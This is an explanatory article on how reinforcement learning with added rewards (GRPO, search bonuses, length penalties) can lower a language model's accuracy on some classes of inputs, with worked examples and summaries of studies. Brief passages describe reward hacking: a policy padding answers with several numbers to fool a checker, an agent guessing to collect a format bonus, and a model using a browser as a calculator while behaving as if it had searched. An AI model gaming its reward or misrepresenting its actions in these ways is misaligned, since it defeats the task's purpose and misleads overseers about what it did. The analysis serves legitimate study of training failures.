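# When a policy learns against the reward signal on selected inputs

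## What does it mean for a policy to learn against its reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it does, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to improve skills such as mathematics, programming and web search, where a program or a second model can check the results. It usually works. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm explained below, reports that a round of reinforcement learning raised a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. But a model can improve on average while getting worse at its main task on some inputs, even though doing the task well on those inputs earns reward. When this happens, the model has learned against its reward signal on those inputs.

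### From a score to an update

A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to an input a probability. During training, the trainer takes an input, say a question, and samples a response, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a right answer on one draw and a wrong one on the next. A checker scores the response, and that number is the *reward*. Then comes the policy-gradient update, a small change to the model's weights. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, writes the core of the update as a product:

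change in weights ∝ (how good the response was) × (the direction that makes this response more likely)

The response becomes more probable if the first factor is positive and less probable if it is negative. Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute that factor.

If updates are weighted by the raw reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they never directly lower the probability of wrong answers, and their size depends heavily on which responses happen to be sampled. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, and the difference is called the *advantage*. A baseline that does not depend on the response makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

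Where does the baseline come from? An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a whole *group* of responses to the same question (64 of them in that paper) and scores them against each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

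GRPO then assigns each response's advantage to every token, or word fragment, in that response. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update and penalises drift from a reference model, but the advantage sets the direction of the update.

Take a group of four responses, one correct and three wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the responses lie 0.75 above it and 0.25 below it. The variance is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (That follows the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives 1.5 and −0.5. The signs do not change.)

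Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages in lopsided groups. In a group of eight with four correct answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1. If only one of the eight is correct, it gets about 2.65. The RLHF Book discusses this bias and a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out.

### Groups with equal scores

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in that case, while other implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator. Both methods give every answer an advantage of zero, so the group provides no signal.

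This happens often, because questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy produce uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and academic partners, discards such questions and keeps sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. When its developers added that step to an already improved recipe, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

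The rule covers anything that all the responses in a group share. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean rises by the same constant and is then subtracted. An added reward can therefore affect what the policy learns only where the sampled responses earn different amounts of it.

### A search assistant with two rewards

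Most ambitious training runs use more than one score. The *primary reward* measures success at the main task, and developers add *auxiliary rewards* for other things they want, such as short answers, a fixed format or tool use. The total reward is usually a weighted sum. *SurgQ-VLM* (2026), a system that answers questions about surgical video, trains on its primary reward, plus 0.3 times a second term, plus 0.05 times a third, minus 0.3 times a length penalty. Removing any single component lowered the system's accuracy measure by about 1.9 percentage points.

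An invented search assistant will serve as the running example. It answers questions and can call a search tool first. Its developers care about correct answers, but they also suspect it of guessing when it ought to look things up, so they pay it for both:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.3 if the assistant searched

Half of its questions concern recent news and half are arithmetic. Each half is a *context*, a class of inputs that share a feature. Searching raises the chance of a correct answer on news from 20% to 80%. It lowers the chance on arithmetic from 84% to 64%, because the assistant calculates well without help and the retrieved pages mostly distract it.

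Real systems contain similar terms. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, a search agent whose retry reward grows with each repeated search as long as the format is valid. *LexiHorizon* (2026) combines a graded accuracy reward with a bonus that rises until the agent has made 30 tool calls. It withholds the bonus from answers that earn no accuracy reward, because rewarding tool use unconditionally could encourage redundant searches.

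That worry is reasonable, and the rule about equal scores helps explain why a small auxiliary reward can still have a large influence. Suppose the assistant answers a question wrong in all four attempts but searches in one of them, earning a bonus of 0.3. The primary reward is equal across the group, so it contributes nothing. The totals are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0, which give an advantage of 1.73 to the attempt that searched and −0.58 to each of the others, the same as if that attempt had been correct and the other three wrong. A bonus of 0.03 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the bonus. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result that the auxiliary weight approximately cancels in a group with equal answer rewards, unless it is so small that the constant in the denominator matters.

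In the opposite group, all four answers are correct and three of them followed a search. The totals are 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0, so the response that didn't use a search gets an advantage of −1.73. The update makes this correct response less likely, a possibility that *GDEPO* (2026) analyses for weighted rewards in general. This is not yet a fall in accuracy, since the responses that gain probability are also correct.

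### A fall, a shortfall and reward hacking

Suppose training raises the share of questions on which the assistant searches from 20% to 95% in both contexts, and changes nothing else. The rest then follows from the figures above.

| Context | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 32% | 77% | 0.38 | 1.055 |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 65% | 0.86 | 0.935 |
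| Average | 56% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.995 |

The arithmetic row shows a *fall*, meaning that the recorded primary reward on a context ends lower than it began while the total reward, or the average over contexts, ends higher. Here, the total reward rose on arithmetic itself because the search bonus more than made up for the lost answers, and average accuracy rose because news questions gained more than arithmetic lost. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would call the run a success. Establishing a fall requires scores for both the starting model and the trained model on the same context.

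A *shortfall* is a milder result. Suppose arithmetic accuracy rises from 80% to 84% with the search bonus, but would have reached 90% without it. The bonus lowered final accuracy by six percentage points, though the policy still improved at arithmetic. Detecting a shortfall requires comparing the final score with that of a second training run without the auxiliary reward, and the starting score plays no part in this comparison.

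In the third case, the recorded primary reward rises while *true performance*, meaning success as an error-free judge would score it, falls. For example, if the checker accepts any response that contains the right number somewhere, the assistant can learn to list several numbers. Recorded accuracy could then rise from 80% to 90% while accuracy as judged by a careful reader falls from 80% to 70%. This is ordinary *reward hacking*, which means earning recorded reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Researchers can detect it with a better judge, but not by studying the training curve further.

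Strictly speaking, only the fall is learning against the reward signal. In a shortfall, the policy moved in the direction the primary reward favours, but not as far. In reward hacking, the policy did what the recorded reward favoured, but that reward was wrong.

The literature does not always distinguish these cases, and much of what looks like evidence for falls is evidence for one of the others. *GeometryZero* (2025), for example, compares 7-billion-parameter models on four mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged 55.63, and GRPO with an unconditional auxiliary reward averaged 54.72. This is a small shortfall, since it is a gap between two finished runs. The auxiliary reward lowered the score by more than four points on Geomverse but raised it by almost four on OlympiadBench. The gap between the runs does not show whether any of these scores dropped below the starting model's.

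"Reward hacking" is also used more loosely, in a sense that overlaps with falls in accuracy. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent whose developers removed a bonus for putting the answer in a box, because the policy had learned to collect it by guessing without making any tool calls. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Both behaviors count as hacking in everyday usage, but establishing that accuracy fell on some class of questions would require a separate before-and-after measurement.

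### Why a fall is puzzling

On an arithmetic question, the search assistant gets one more point for a right answer than for a wrong one, whether or not it searches. This reward difference stays the same throughout training, so why does the assistant get worse at these questions?

A policy trained on one question with one accurate reward should not learn against that reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) models GRPO as a kind of natural selection in which responses with above-average rewards gain probability and the others lose it. In the simplest version of the model, which has only good and bad responses, accuracy rises whenever good responses have the higher expected advantage, as they always do when an accurate checker supplies the only reward.

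Real training departs from that picture because policy gradient climbs one number for everything at once. The number is the expected total reward, averaged over all inputs. For the search assistant it is:

½ × (news accuracy + 0.3 × news search rate) + ½ × (arithmetic accuracy + 0.3 × arithmetic search rate)

A small enough step along the exact gradient raises this sum, but any one of its four terms may fall. Arithmetic accuracy is one of those terms, and it can fall whenever the same change in behaviour raises the other terms by more in total. In the table, the sum rises from 0.62 to 0.995, so the policy has improved on its objective even though arithmetic accuracy fell. That fall is "against the reward" only if "the reward" means the primary reward on that context, which is often what the developers mean by it.

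Even the guarantee for the sum is weaker in practice than in theory. The trainer estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and GRPO's normalisation and clipping change it further. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a toy choice between two options that were equally good on average, and the policy drifted toward whichever one it preferred at the start. In their language-model experiments, GRPO improved the policy under one random seed and made it worse under another. So a small fall in a single run may have no interesting cause.

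If a fall is too large or too regular to be noise, there are four explanations to consider. Auxiliary rewards can outweigh the primary one if the responses that earn them also tend to fail at the main task. The primary reward can be wrong on certain inputs because the checker misjudges the answers, so true performance drops even as the recorded score improves. Training on some inputs can damage performance on others because the policy uses the same weights for every input, so an update computed on news questions also changes how the assistant handles arithmetic. Finally, a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs can escape correction, for instance when every response sampled on one of those inputs shows it and the scores in the group are equal.

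## How can the total reward rise while the main reward falls?

An added reward can lower accuracy on a class of questions even when the checker makes no mistakes and the assistant trains on nothing else. Whether it does depends on how the two rewards vary among the policy's current responses and on the added reward's weight. A short formula gives the exact condition in an idealised version of training.

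### The covariance condition

Suppose the questions in a context are so alike that one set of probabilities describes how the policy answers all of them. Response i has probability pᵢ and total reward R = r₁ + w·r₂, where r₁ is the primary reward, r₂ the auxiliary reward and w its weight. In the idealised flow, a response gains probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above the average:

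rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (Rᵢ − average R)

This is the replicator equation, the model of natural selection that Rad and colleagues apply to GRPO. To find out what happens to the average primary reward, multiply each response's r₁ by the rate at which its probability changes, and add up the results:

rate of change of average r₁ = Σ pᵢ × (Rᵢ − average R) × r₁ᵢ = Cov(R, r₁) = Var(r₁) + w·Cov(r₁, r₂)

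The variance, Var, is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. The covariance, Cov, is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, so it is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. (The sum is a covariance because the changes in probability add up to zero, so subtracting the mean from r₁ makes no difference.)

The same calculation with R in place of r₁ gives the rate for the total reward, which is Cov(R, R), or simply Var(R). A variance is never negative, so the total can't fall. The primary reward, on the other hand, falls exactly when

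w·Cov(r₁, r₂) < −Var(r₁)

Both results are standard in evolutionary theory. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the general form of the first, that selection changes the mean of any trait by its covariance with fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) derives the second, that mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness when each type's fitness stays constant. A trait associated with low fitness therefore becomes rarer while mean fitness rises, and answering correctly can be such a trait.

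### The search assistant on hard arithmetic

Take a harder set of arithmetic questions, on which the search assistant starts at 40% accuracy and searches half the time. It gets 70% right without a search but only 10% right with one. The table shows its four kinds of response and how each compares with the average when the search bonus is 1 and when it is 2. (These bonuses are much larger than the 0.3 used before.)

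| Response | Probability | Total, w = 1 | Against average of 0.9 | Total, w = 2 | Against average of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, searched | 0.05 | 2 | +1.1 | 3 | +1.6 |
| Correct, no search | 0.35 | 1 | +0.1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, searched | 0.45 | 1 | +0.1 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Wrong, no search | 0.15 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.4 |

The variance of correctness is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If searching and correctness were unrelated, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of responses would have both. Only 5% do, so the covariance is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. With a bonus of 1, accuracy rises at a rate of 0.24 − 0.15 = +0.09. With a bonus of 2, the rate is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, so accuracy falls. The two terms cancel when the bonus is 0.24 ÷ 0.15 = 1.6.

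The table shows why accuracy falls when the bonus is 2. Most correct answers come without a search and score below average, so they become less likely. The responses that become more likely are mostly wrong. Meanwhile, the total reward rises at a rate of 0.64, which is its variance.

Suppose news questions start with the same 40% accuracy and 50% search rate, but the pattern is reversed, so that 35% of all responses search and are correct, while only 5% are correct without searching. The covariance is +0.15, and with a bonus of 2, accuracy rises at 0.24 + 0.30 = +0.54. If 90% of the questions are about news and 10% are hard arithmetic, average accuracy rises at 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1 × 0.06 = +0.48. The fall on arithmetic offsets about 1% of the gain from news, which is too little to notice in the average.

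The variances alone would not reveal it either. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the correlation between a reward component and GRPO's advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. This formula explains why a component that varies a lot tends to dominate, but it holds only if the components are uncorrelated, and it always gives a positive number. On hard arithmetic with a bonus of 2, it would give +0.61 for correctness, whereas the actual correlation is −0.15. Standardising each component before adding them changes the effective weights, but *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that each component's covariance with the sum still depends on how the components correlate.

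### Why a much smaller bonus can be enough

With a bonus of only 0.3, the assistant's accuracy on ordinary arithmetic fell from 80% to 65%. This could not happen in the replicator flow if each reward were either earned in full or not at all, because with a bonus below 1, every correct response would outscore every wrong one.

In that example, training changed only how often the assistant searched. Its chance of being right stayed at 64% after a search and 84% without one. Searching therefore earned an average total reward of 0.64 + 0.3 = 0.94, compared with 0.84 for not searching, so training favored searching.

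The covariance condition still applies, but it must use the variance between those two options. At the initial search rate of 20%, this variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.0064, and the covariance is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. The threshold is the variance divided by the size of the covariance, or 0.2, which equals the accuracy lost by searching. If training could select among finished responses, favouring the correct ones directly, the variance would be 0.16 and the threshold would be 5.

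Real models probably lie between these extremes. A policy can easily learn to call a tool more often, but learning to use the results better may take much longer, and some of the variation in correctness is luck, such as which pages the search engine returns. The more correctness depends on things the policy can't yet control, the smaller the bonus needed to lower correctness. GRPO can make the necessary bonus smaller still, because it turns even a tiny bonus into full-sized advantages whenever all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong.

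The covariance condition also applies to a simpler training method, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies this method and separates choice from luck in a similar way, by measuring how much the choice of action changes the probability of success. Russo proves that when developers use a stand-in, or proxy, to decide which attempts count as successes, the expected gain in true success from changing the choice at any one step has the same sign as the correlation between the true advantage and the proxy's advantage.

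Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine give an average reward of 0.5, with many results close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably gives around 0.9. If only rewards above a fairly high threshold count as successes, the reliable option is easier to distinguish from the others, and the policy improves faster than it would with the true reward. But if the threshold is too high, the volatile options exceed it more often than the reliable one does, and the average true reward falls.

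### Temporary and lasting falls

The covariance condition describes the direction of change at one moment. As training changes the probabilities, the variance and covariance change too, so a fall in the main reward may reverse.

With fixed rewards, the replicator equation has an exact solution in which each response's probability at time t is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R·t), where R is the response's reward. If one response scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, though the choice of unit is arbitrary. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the step-by-step counterpart for natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

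The next table follows hard arithmetic with a bonus of 2. The last two columns use a different starting point, in which no response includes both a search and a correct answer. The 5% of responses that had both are instead correct answers without a search, so accuracy still starts at 40%.

| Time | Accuracy | Responses with a search | Total reward | Accuracy without the combined response | Total reward without it |
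|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 1.40 | 40% | 1.30 |
| 1 | 36% | 80% | 1.95 | 24% | 1.70 |
| 2 | 48% | 94% | 2.36 | 11% | 1.88 |
| 3 | 69% | 99% | 2.67 | 4% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 94% | nearly 100% | 2.94 | 0.6% | 1.99 |

In the original case, accuracy dips to about 36%, returns to its starting level at around t = 1.5 and reaches 94% by t = 5. Correct answers with a search have the highest total reward, so they eventually become the most common response. At first, though, wrong answers with a search outnumber them nine to one and take most of the probability that the other responses lose. Correct answers with a search score one point more than these wrong answers and overtake them at about t = 2.2.

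If that response never occurs, wrong answers with a search earn the highest total reward. Accuracy then falls below 1%, while the total reward rises from 1.30 to 1.99. If 90% of the questions were news questions, on which accuracy rises above 99%, average accuracy would still reach about 90%.

So the outcome depends on whether the highest-reward response that the policy can produce is also correct. The initial change in accuracy is a poor guide to this, and an early rise can also mislead. With a bonus of 1.1 and no response that combines a search with a correct answer, accuracy first rises from 40% to about 42%. It later falls toward zero because a wrong answer with a search receives a reward of 1.1, while a correct answer without one receives 1.

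Rad and colleagues note that in their model a kind of response with zero initial probability stays at zero, because the update has nothing to amplify. A language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero, and updates on other questions can make it more likely, since all inputs share the same weights. In practice, recovery depends on whether the response is sampled. In the smooth flow, rarity only delays the recovery. If the combined response started at 0.01% instead of 5%, it would overtake the wrong answers at around t = 8.4. But in real training with groups of eight, a response that rare would appear in fewer than one group in a thousand, and the run might end before it had any influence. Even a temporary fall remains in the released model if the developers stop training at t = 1.

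A constant reward drops out of the advantages (*Goldilocks RL*), which helps explain why accuracy can recover. Once the assistant searches every time, the bonus is constant, so its covariance with r₁ is zero. Accuracy then changes at the rate Var(r₁), so it can only rise.

A bonus that is constant within a group only helps if the policy still produces some correct answers that earn it. Otherwise, the few remaining correct answers all come without a search. When one appears in a group, the bonus varies within that group, and with a weight of 2 the correct answer again scores below the wrong ones. The bonus also has to be exactly constant. At a search rate of 95%, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one response without a search, and the bonus still affects learning in those groups.

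### What ordinary gradient steps change

The replicator equation is a simplification. A language model turns a set of adjustable scores, called logits, into probabilities with a function called softmax. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that natural gradient steps on such scores produce the replicator equation exactly, whereas plain gradient steps produce something that only resembles it. With plain steps, each score changes at a rate of pᵢ × (Rᵢ − average R), and the primary reward changes at the rate

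Σ pᵢ² × (r₁ᵢ − average r₁) × (Rᵢ − average R)

Plain gradient steps follow the covariance formula with squared probabilities as weights, so common responses count for more and rare ones for less. On hard arithmetic, this reduces the bonus above which accuracy falls from 1.6 in the replicator flow to about 1.13. A bonus of 1.3 would therefore lower accuracy under plain gradient steps but raise it in the replicator flow.

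The squared weights also slow the recovery. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) points out that softmax policy gradient can be very slow to raise the probability of an action that has become rare. The paper tests this on a repeated coin-matching game in which the opponent switched sides 40% of the way through. When a third, useless action was added, the softmax learner adapted so slowly that its losses relative to the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. A learner that follows the replicator equation more closely kept those losses constant.

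For the search assistant, with a bonus of 2 and the original starting probabilities, plain softmax steps lower accuracy from 40% to about 7%, compared with 36% in the replicator flow. Accuracy also takes more than twenty times as long to return to 40%, even though the two flows start at nearly the same speed. The fall is still temporary, since the highest-reward option also wins in the long run under softmax steps, as Barzdukas and colleagues prove. But a developer who saw accuracy drop that far would have little reason to expect it to recover.

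GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters less here because, in a large group from a single context, it scales every advantage by the same factor. This changes the speed of training but not its direction or the depth of the dip. The larger uncertainty is whether such formulas describe real language models well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related covariance formula, which predicts how quickly a model's outputs lose variety, and found only weak correlations with the measured changes. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. The covariance condition is therefore more useful for explaining why a fall can happen, and in which contexts to look for one, than for predicting its size.

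### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

When the combined response is available on hard arithmetic, the response with the highest total reward is correct even with the search bonus, but accuracy still falls while the policy is learning to give it. The best-known guarantee about added rewards has a similar limit, because it applies to the policy that training ends with and doesn't cover how training gets there.

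Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing which policy is best. Their answer applies to tasks that unfold in steps. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following reward to each move from s to the next state s′:

added reward = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole attempt, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because the learner loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, this leaves only the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The first state does not depend on the policy. If the potential at the end is zero, or discounting reduces it to zero, every policy's expected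 reward shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, riding in circles gains more points than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A potential-based reward prevents this by taking away 3 points for each move back.

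Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of step reward is safe in every environment, although a different bonus may be harmless in a particular one. The search bonus is close to the safe form. If the potential is 0 before the assistant has searched and 2 afterwards, with no discounting, the first search earns 2 points. At the end of the response the potential must return to 0, which subtracts 2 points. An ordinary search bonus leaves out this deduction. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that breaking this end condition changes the solution the learner converges to.

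If the reward added for searching is later subtracted, searching adds nothing to the total score of a complete response. GRPO scores complete responses, so the added reward would have no effect on it. Potential-based rewards are useful to algorithms that estimate the value of each step separately, because these rewards provide feedback before the final result is known.

For those algorithms, the guarantee covers the best policy but not how the learner reaches it. If the learner knew the exact value of every action, the added reward wouldn't affect its learning either, because it shifts the values of all the actions in a state equally. Real learners have to estimate these values. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora (2003) that adding a potential-based reward to Q-learning is equivalent to starting the learner with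 different estimates. An assistant that has learned about the 2 points for searching, but not yet about the repayment, will overrate searching. Its accuracy on arithmetic can drop until its estimates account for the repayment.

Bahrpeyma makes the same point about potentials that change during training, where the theorem keeps the set of best policies the same but doesn't determine how learning proceeds over any finite time. The review also cites Müller and Kudenko (2025), who found in experiments with neural networks that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved the shaping, though in theory it should make no difference.

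## On which inputs do length, format and other added rewards cost accuracy?

According to the covariance condition, an added reward can lower accuracy on inputs where the responses that earn it tend to be wrong. A reward for short answers therefore seems most likely to lower accuracy on problems that need long reasoning, but experiments support this only in part. Length penalties have lowered accuracy on competition mathematics, but also on grade-school word problems, and the questions most sensitive to length seem to be those a model gets right some of the time. There is much less evidence on rewards tied to format, sources or tool use, because most studies report only an average over all inputs.

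### How a length penalty acts on hard and easy problems

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering, which takes time and money, so developers often add a penalty for length. A common version gives a correct answer a reward of 1 minus a small amount per token, and a wrong answer 0.

Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens. Two of eight attempts at a hard problem are correct, one with 5,000 tokens and the other with 15,000, so they earn 0.75 and 0.25. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 2.5 and 0.5. Without the penalty, both would be 1.73. Training still favours the long correct answer over the wrong ones, but much less strongly.

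*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this effect to the baseline. Wrong answers earn 0 whatever their length, which lowers the group average. As a result, the update compares each correct answer's length with the average correct length multiplied by the share of answers that are correct. In the example, that is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 tokens, so even the shorter correct answer counts as too long.

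In the example below, which uses invented figures, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. As with the small search bonus, accuracy can still fall if the policy can choose how long it reasons but not whether the reasoning succeeds. Training then favours the length with the highest expected reward, which is the chance of success times the reward for a success of that length.

| Problem | Tokens | Chance of success | Expected reward, penalty 0.05 | Expected reward, penalty 0.02 |
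|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Easy | 500 | 93% | 0.91 | 0.92 |

With a penalty of 0.05, the shorter response earns more reward on both problems, and accuracy falls by ten percentage points on the hard one and two on the easy one. With a penalty of 0.02, the shorter response earns more reward only on the easy problem. So a fixed penalty doesn't have to lower accuracy on hard problems, but the safe level depends on how long their solutions are.

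Easy problems also pose a risk under GRPO with a length reward, because when every attempt in a group is correct, even small differences in length produce full-sized advantages. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this combination in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* and abandoned it for this reason. Training shortened responses very quickly and reduced accuracy.

### Which benchmarks lost accuracy

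Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 problems from the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. They tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH benchmark) and recent exams from the two competitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training with a fixed length penalty.

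| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: before | Correctness only | With penalty | DeepScaleR: before | Correctness only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2 | 85.1 | 76.1 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 77.2 |
| MATH500 | 85.0 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 27.5 |

The first model's accuracy fell by about five points on GSM8K. It rose on the two competitions, but by less than it did without the penalty. Its average over the four benchmarks barely changed, from 65.0% to 64.6%. DeepScaleR, which had already been through reinforcement learning, lost accuracy on all four. Both models lost the most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, although the paper stresses the damage to hard problems. Their responses also shrank most on GSM8K. The first model's went from 1,683 tokens to 421, a cut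 of 75%, compared with 16% on AIME.

The shortfalls in this table do not reflect the penalty alone, because the penalised runs used GRPO and the others used RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. A second experiment in the paper isolates the penalty's effect better. The method that Peng and colleagues propose compares lengths only among correct answers and weakens the penalty when few answers in the group are correct. Without that weakening, the first model's accuracy was 4.6 points lower on AIME 2025, the harder benchmark (21.9% instead of 26.5%), and practically the same on MATH500. Restoring the diluted baseline instead lowered AIME accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the penalty's fixed strength seems to have been the larger problem.

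Ling and colleagues found larger accuracy losses on harder benchmarks, the opposite of the pattern in the first table. Their reward for a correct answer is 1 + α/√length, where α sets how strongly the reward favors short answers, and a wrong answer earns 0. The formula is meant to avoid shortening long solutions to hard problems. With α = 4, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 100 raises its reward from 1.2 to 1.4, but cutting one from 10,000 to 6,400 raises it only from 1.04 to 1.05.

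They trained two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill on 3,200 GSM8K questions and averaged three training runs for each setting. The next table gives accuracy in per cent at a moderate strength and at the strongest one they tried. (The paper's headline results for the smaller model combine two strengths, so these figures come from its full list.)

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: before | α = 2 | α = 30 | 7B model: before | α = 4 | α = 10 |
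|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 86.2 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 87.6 |
| MATH500 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 42.3 |

At the strongest setting, the smaller model still gained three points on GSM8K but lost eight on MATH500 and six on AIME. The larger model lost five points on GSM8K and more than twelve on each of the others. The table has no run with the correctness reward alone, so it can't show whether either model did worse than it would have with only that reward.

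The training data may partly explain why accuracy suffered most on the easiest benchmark in one study and least in the other. Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, with responses capped at 2,000 tokens, so the lenient treatment of long answers rarely applied and the policy was never rewarded for solving competition problems correctly. Peng and colleagues trained only on competition problems, so their policy was never rewarded for correct answers on GSM8K. But MATH500 was also outside their training set and accuracy on it barely changed, so the training data can't be the whole explanation.

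### Questions that a model sometimes gets right

A benchmark is a crude measure of difficulty because it mixes questions a given model can answer easily with questions it can't answer. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead sorted questions by solve rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. They were testing an assumption behind many adaptive penalties, that models gain more from long reasoning on harder questions.

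They first sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH500. On questions with a solve rate between 25% and 75%, accuracy peaked when an answer was about as long as the average correct answer to that question, or slightly shorter. It dropped for much shorter or longer answers. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference.

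Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that solves a question 2% of the time can lose at most two percentage points of accuracy on it, however the length of its answers changes. The comparison also doesn't establish causation, since an answer may be long because the model is stuck.

In training experiments by He and colleagues, a length penalty lowered accuracy only on the easiest questions, and only slightly. They trained the models on MATH with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the response's length as a fraction of the 6,144-token limit. Responses became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy mostly stayed near its starting level on questions with a solve rate below 25%, and it often rose on partly solvable ones.

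How small is unclear, because the paper presents these results as heatmaps without an average for each group. The comparison is also with the untrained model. Training with the correctness reward alone might have raised accuracy on partly solvable questions more, in which case the added rewards limited the gain. Some of the rise may also be chance, since questions a model happened to do badly on at first tend to show better results when tested again.

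Larger falls in accuracy came later in training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses collapsed in length after about step 35, and accuracy dropped even among responses that contained a final answer. The 4-billion-parameter model increasingly failed to give a final answer, and its wrong responses grew longer again. The largest model was more stable. He and colleagues suggest that the reward did nothing to preserve useful progress towards a solution. This is plausible because the reward formula also penalises wrong answers for their length, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest advantage. The paper does not break these later falls down by solve rate.

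Rewarding length instead of penalizing it didn't help either. Responses hit the token limit, and the share that reached a final answer dropped to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest.

An adaptive length penalty can also lower accuracy. In the same paper, DAST, which sets its length penalty by estimated difficulty, lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 46.5% to 32.5% on AIME 2025 and from 90.2% to 86.7% on MATH500. Plain GRPO raised both scores. The paper reports DAST's falls by benchmark, and its responses on AIME also became longer.

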